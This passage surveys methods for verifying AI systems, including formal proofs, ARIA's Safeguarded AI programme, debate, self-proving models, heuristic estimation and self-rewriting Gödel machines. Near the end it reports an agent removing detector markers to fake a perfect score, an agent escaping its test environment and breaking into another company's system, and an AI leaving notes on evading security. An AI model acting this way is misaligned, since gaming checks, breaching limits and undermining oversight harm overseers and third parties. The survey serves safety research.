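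A proof is only as good as the specification it refers to. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define harm formally or to extract a chatbot's beliefs from its network. They also warn against convenient substitutes, because a measure that tracks harm well under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable AI searches for plans that score well on it (Goodhart's law).

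When part of a system is hard to specify, researchers can specify the whole system instead. Nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian", but "the car does not hit anybody" is much easier to state, given a model of positions and speeds. Researchers can also require a property that is stricter than safety but easier to define, such as having no incentive to influence the outside world, though this may also rule out most of what makes an AI useful. A third option is to train a system to learn the specification from human choices, but the data usually fit many different specifications, and the learned one is hard to inspect.

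Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier cases. They say it is "quite easy" to write a specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But that specification permits entry by someone who has stolen a valid password, and it does not cover attacks on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. The proofs were presumably valid, but they assumed the chips were more reliable than they were.

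Both papers predict that AI will help, for example by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. I think this is the right comparison for choosing between methods, but it gives no reason to trust a system that has passed a check against the wrong formula.

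### Whether anyone can find the proofs

Checking a proof is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Necula and Lee's packet filters contain no loops. When they tried a 39-instruction routine with a loop, they had to write the loop's invariant by hand because their software could not find it. An invariant is a statement that holds on every pass through the loop, like a = q·b + r in the division program. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the number of decisions a program makes in a row, since 20 yes-or-no decisions give about a million paths.

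The sender can change the program to make the proof easier, as with the extra condition on the drain valve. For example, adding an instruction that checks an address before using it makes the program slightly slower but the proof much shorter. The AI has to prove something only about the programs it submits, and it can write them with the proof in mind. This also answers the worry in *On Controllability of AI* that proving anything interesting about extremely complex systems is probably impossible.

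Even so, proof size has caused real projects to fail. eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, but its built-in verifier rejects some safe programs because its analysis is too coarse. *Keel* (2026) reports that ExoBPF, an earlier attempt to use proof-carrying code in eBPF, produced very large proofs, and the project disbanded. Later systems generate the proofs automatically with a standard solver, but users have to trust both the proof rules and the checker in the kernel. Keel removes the need for that trust by using a verified checker.

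Tegmark and Omohundro treat finding proofs as a search problem like those AI has already mastered in chess and Go. The number of candidate proofs doubles with each additional binary digit, so a proof of 200 digits is one of about 10⁶⁰ candidates. Splitting the claim into two steps with proofs of 100 digits each reduces the total to about 10³⁰. The hard part is guessing the right intermediate step. They expect language models to do this well, because programmers usually have an informal argument for why their code works, which can guide the choice of steps.

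Their evidence was the rapid progress of AI provers on Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the library's theorems in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. But people had already stated and proved those theorems, whereas for a new program somebody also has to work out what to prove.

A much smaller certificate can replace some proofs. Suppose a controller holds a reactor near a target temperature, and we can show that each step shrinks the deviation to at most 0.9 times its previous size. A reactor that starts within 10 degrees of the target then stays within 10 degrees forever, and we can prove this without tracing its possible histories. Engineers call a quantity that shrinks this way a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems, researchers now train a neural network to serve as one. The training doesn't have to be trusted, but a verifier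 still has to confirm that the network's output falls at every step. This check uses the tools described for trained networks and has the same limits.

The AI that searches for proofs could itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. This would limit its information about the world, but it could still find bugs in the theorem prover. AI systems found several of the 2026 bugs in the kernel of the theorem prover Lean.

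### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has funded an attempt to build these tools through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only outputs with mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only in this way.

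ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning side, but cancelled that strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have the skills a specialised team would have used the money to develop. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no team.

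Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims from May 2026, she confirmed that the £18 million had gone to tools for modelling and proof. A second reason she gave for the new direction was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity, explaining that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

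The revision changes the purpose of the proofs. Under the original plan, they would have restricted what a powerful AI could do. Under the revised one, AI mainly writes proofs about ordinary software, so that the software can withstand attackers who have powerful AI. That could make society safer, but it wouldn't establish whether a given AI is safe. The revision also weakens the hope that hardware everywhere will one day block unproven code, since that would require the kind of agreement Ammann no longer expects in time.

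Cybersecurity is still a sensible place to start, because the objections about world models and specifications are weaker there. A program's environment is mostly other programs, which people can describe exactly, and many security requirements are short. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already shown in its HACMS programme that verified components, including the seL4 kernel, could withstand sustained attack by experts, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use.

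Interest extends beyond ARIA but is not overwhelming. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most to secure AI. Formal verification of security properties, such as a provable barrier against an AI copying data out without permission, ranked ninth in importance. The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company whose products could benefit from that recommendation.

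The obstacle has been labour. People wrote seL4 and its proofs with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort", and the effort has grown steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this, and cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But the test involved writing code, so it provides little evidence about how well AI can prove code correct. Ammann leaves open how quickly AI can increase the size and variety of verified systems.

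Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will also use the tools to train their models. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may learn to exploit gaps in the tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But a model can still exploit a gap in the specification, such as the missing limit on the remainder in the division example, and be rewarded even if the proof checker has no flaws. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest more on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways to help people review these, for example by showing them borderline cases and hidden assumptions.

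ARIA's first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. In a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invited further teams to apply at any time, although it had not yet announced the winners of the first call. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each finished system. If the proofs are valid, the attackers will have to look for what the proofs leave out, such as a requirement nobody wrote down or a chip that behaves differently from its formal model.

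## Verification by interaction, estimate and test

In 2015, Russell and colleagues left open whether similar problems would arise "with other verification methods of similar strength". A verifier that cannot get a formal proof can still question the system, estimate its behaviour from its parameters, or test it. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to these methods, but each gives a weaker or narrower assurance than a proof. Self-reference also often causes other problems for them.

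### Checking a prover with random questions

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has much more and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim. A dishonest prover, however powerful, must not be able to convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability, called the soundness error. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) credits the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and formalises both interactive proofs and a well-known example, the sum-check protocol, in Isabelle/HOL.

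Suppose the chemical plant has two valves, each closed (0) or open (1), and a setting is dangerous if at least one valve is open. The polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 for dangerous settings and 0 for the safe one, so its sum over all four settings is the number of dangerous ones. The correct total is 3, but a dishonest prover claims it is 2. Both sides calculate with remainders after division by the prime number 101.

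1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The correct answer is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 2x instead, whose values add up to 2.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 20, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 20. The correct value is 11.
3. The verifier asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The correct answer is 10 − 9y, but the prover sends the constant 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20.
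4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and calculates g(10, 7) itself. The result is −53, which leaves remainder 48. The prover's formula gives 10, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover avoids detection only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which a false formula agrees with the correct one. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers, so the chance of this happening in either of the two rounds is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

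With 20 switches, the prover must add about a million values, while the verifier needs only 20 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. If each variable appears only to the first power and the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most about one in 10¹⁷. *State of the Art Report* (2023) reviews Adi Shamir's 1992 result that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

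The verifier here accepts a claim without seeing a complete proof of it. T could not justify this step for proofs in T, but it can prove in general that false claims rarely pass the sum-check. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the argument is about polynomials and does not assume that T's own proofs are sound. A parent that tolerates a tiny risk of error could therefore approve a successor that acts only on claims that pass the check.

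Those claims must be about finite computations, such as "this plan causes no accident in the next 1,000 steps". The bounded consistency claim Con(T, n) is one, because it is the claim that the number of proofs of 0 = 1 in T with at most n symbols is zero. The verifier's work would grow only as a fixed power of n, but the known method requires the honest prover to add up a value for every possible text of that length, which is infeasible even for 1,000 symbols.

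### Debate before a human judge

The last step of the sum-check puts x = 10 into the polynomial. A person can judge whether an open valve is dangerous, but a valve has no position 10 to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but has no known formula. Shamir's theorem fails for computations that consult such a box.

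"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023) builds on debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. In the paper's simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step of its work, debater B points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest B can find a mistake if A made one, and if A made none, any step B picks will pass. A task with a million steps therefore needs only a small, fixed amount of human judgement. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, and the judge needs far less.

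People disagree, so a more realistic protocol uses probabilities. Suppose A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one as flawed. A has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If B objects, human raters assess the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

In this version the correct side wins with a probability of at least 60%, and taking the majority result of about 130 independent debates would raise this to 99%. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task, but with the constants printed in the paper, one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements, even if the final result is only weakly sensitive to individual answers. If the result is more sensitive, the number grows with the square of that sensitivity. The paper's Lean formalisation uses different constants.

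The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with unlimited patience could check the whole transcript. People take part only during training. When the system is in use, A's answer stands unless B objects, so the answer's reliability depends on whether training has made B a good critic.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When an argument is too long to write out, the debaters can split a claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat until a person can judge what is left. This exposes the debate to obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two large primes. Debater A claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that each contains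 no factor. Debater B can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But B would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method does this quickly.

Their protocol changes B's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. A, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. B, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. A then chooses a subclaim to pursue, says whether B's estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward only if it is right. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. B can give each a 90% chance of being true. A gains very little by disputing any of these estimates, since it has no better information.

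This protects the judge from bad arguments but also rejects some good ones. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ, which limits how many times larger the doubt about the conclusion can be than the doubts about the subclaims. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority, ρ is 4.

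The claim that none of 100 steps is an accident is much less stable. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being an accident and at most one accident can occur, the whole claim has a 10% chance of being false, so ρ is 100. Ordinary mathematical proofs have the same form, because one wrong step invalidates the proof. The protocol saves the most work compared with checking a complete argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but in this example both are 100.

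Long debates also increase the computation that the guarantee may require. With ρ = 4 and ten levels of subclaims, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only about one in 4 million. To keep B's errors below that, the theorem's limit on B's computation has to include a factor of about 18 trillion. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake.

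Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which has to be truthful. They use a single prover instead and assume that the result of the computation is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then spot-check. If the result stays the same despite errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier needs on the order of 100 checks, however long the task, provided the prover has limited computing power. They also show that a single question is enough if the black box is a low-degree polynomial, like g in the sum-check.

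No single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which relies on computations whose result depends on every answer the black box gives. A safety claim that one bad step would refute also depends on every answer. If one answer in a million is wrong, 500 random checks will miss it 99.95% of the time.

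Debate avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because nobody has to prove that the debaters reason soundly. But the best available critic of a capable AI system is another system about equally capable, and the theorems about debate show only that a good critic exists or that certain training outcomes would be good, not that training will reach those outcomes. Human judges add further errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the case where a person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes.

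### Models that prove their own answers

When a task has an exact definition, developers can write the verifier by hand and train a model to satisfy it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such a model self-proving in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove each answer.

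The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 48·(−1) + 18·3 = 6. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
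|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reward method needed no example proofs of its own, but it took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for the others. Amit and colleagues also prove that learning from examples works under assumptions such as concavity, which they acknowledge do not hold for deep networks.

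The percentages are averages over inputs like those in training and could be much lower on other inputs. Regardless of these percentages, the guarantee for an accepted answer holds for every input and every model, including a malicious one. Self-reference is not a problem because the verifier is a short program that people can prove sound, and it does not have to analyze the model's reasoning. However, each task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers, which could extend the method to tasks without an exact definition, but users would then have to trust a second network.

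### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters. Christiano and colleagues set out the approach in 2022. The estimator treats quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them, and then revises its estimate. A new observation can raise or lower the estimate, but it cannot overturn a valid proof.

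The two-unit valve network from the discussion of trained networks shows how this works. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = h₁ − h₂. Suppose the requested change x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we want the variance of y, which is the average squared distance of y from its mean.

1. Each hidden unit has a mean of 1/4 and a mean square of 1/6, so its variance is 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48.
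2. If the units are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, 10/48, or about 0.21.
3. Somebody points out that the two units are never both positive. The mean of h₁·h₂ is therefore 0, while independence would make it 1/16. The covariance, which measures how the two vary together, is −1/16.
4. The variance of a difference falls by twice the covariance, so the estimate rises by 1/8 to 1/3. This is exactly right, since y always equals x.

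Heuristic arguments could help with the small residues that ruined many of the compact proofs, because most of these residues should cancel out if they are independent, as the heuristic estimate assumes. The estimate may then be far more accurate than the proven bound, but nobody can be certain that it is.

Researchers normally estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs. This works badly for rare failures, because one that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million trials. *Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) refocused its research on beating random sampling. ARC's guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* explains this as the idea that a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

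*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (ARC, May 2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks, with many units per layer and random parameters. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any input. For wide networks, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, both in theory and in experiments. ARC has since announced a contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

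Independence is a much safer assumption for networks with random parameters than for trained ones, because random networks have not learned anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) account of the result, acknowledges that the methods must handle trained networks to be of practical use. This may be very hard. In *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models, ARC writes that matching sampling on a model with only 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough".

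Even a much better estimator could fail on systems that can run it. Suppose a successor runs the estimator on its own code and opens the drain valve exactly when the estimated probability of doing so is below 50%. The valve opens if the estimate is 20% and stays closed if it is 80%, so the estimate is always wrong by at least 50 percentage points. By this argument, which also underlies the halting problem, an estimator can be reliable only for systems that cannot predict its output or do not act on it.

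### The Gödel machine and its Darwinian successor

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program works on its task, while another searches through proofs in a theory that describes the machine's hardware, code and surroundings. The machine switches to new code if it proves that switching now has a higher expected reward than continuing to search. This comparison keeps the machine from accepting a small improvement when it can expect to find a better one soon.

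The Löbian obstacle affects some rewrites more than others. T may well be able to prove that a faster sorting routine is a gain if the rest of the program stays the same. A faster proof search should be just as useful, but it is harder to justify. It leads to more rewrites, which helps only if the rewrites that T proves to be gains really are gains. This condition is again the reflection principle, with "is a gain" in place of "is safe", and a consistent T cannot prove it in general. If T is sound, every rewrite the machine makes is a gain in expectation, but the machine may have to pass up improvements that would speed up its own development.

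In practice the machine would probably get stuck much earlier. Schlak (2026) notes in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that such proofs are very hard to construct. T would also need an accurate description of the machine's surroundings, and guaranteed safe AI has the same difficulty with its world models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, uses benchmarks instead of proofs. It starts with a coding agent built around a language model. The agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. Working versions go into an archive, and later versions can descend from any of them, even those with mediocre scores. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model's parameters stayed fixed throughout.

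Löb's theorem does not apply to this system because the system does not rely on proofs. This also limits its assurance, since a higher score shows only that the new version does better, or appears to do better, on the tasks tested. In one experiment, researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools, and one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector relied on. A system that can rewrite itself may also be able to interfere with the test. A proof checker with a fixed theory is much harder to fool in this way, though the kernel bugs in Lean show that it is possible.

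Tests also need huge numbers of trials to establish very low risks. If 3,000 randomly chosen trials produce no accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one in 1,000. For Fallenstein's billion rewrites, the allowed risk was about one in 100 billion each, and confirming that would take 300 billion trials without an accident per rewrite. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

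### How laboratories check AI-written AI

AI companies already use AI to build its successors, and human review is still central to checking the results. Schlak reports that Anthropic's developers have AI write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems but must check it line by line, because too much of it does not work. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI when he spoke to Schlak, called verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. The companies also have to test the finished model, because reading the training code can catch errors in it but cannot show what a network will learn when the code runs.

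Such tests depend on the model staying inside the test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broken into another AI company's system, and that nobody had noticed for several days. Schlak also cites a Reuters report, based on several unnamed sources, that one of OpenAI's AI systems had left notes on how future versions could get around internal security measures. It is unclear whether either of the models involved in the escape wrote them. If a model can pass such information to its successors, a test may not remain sound for the next generation.
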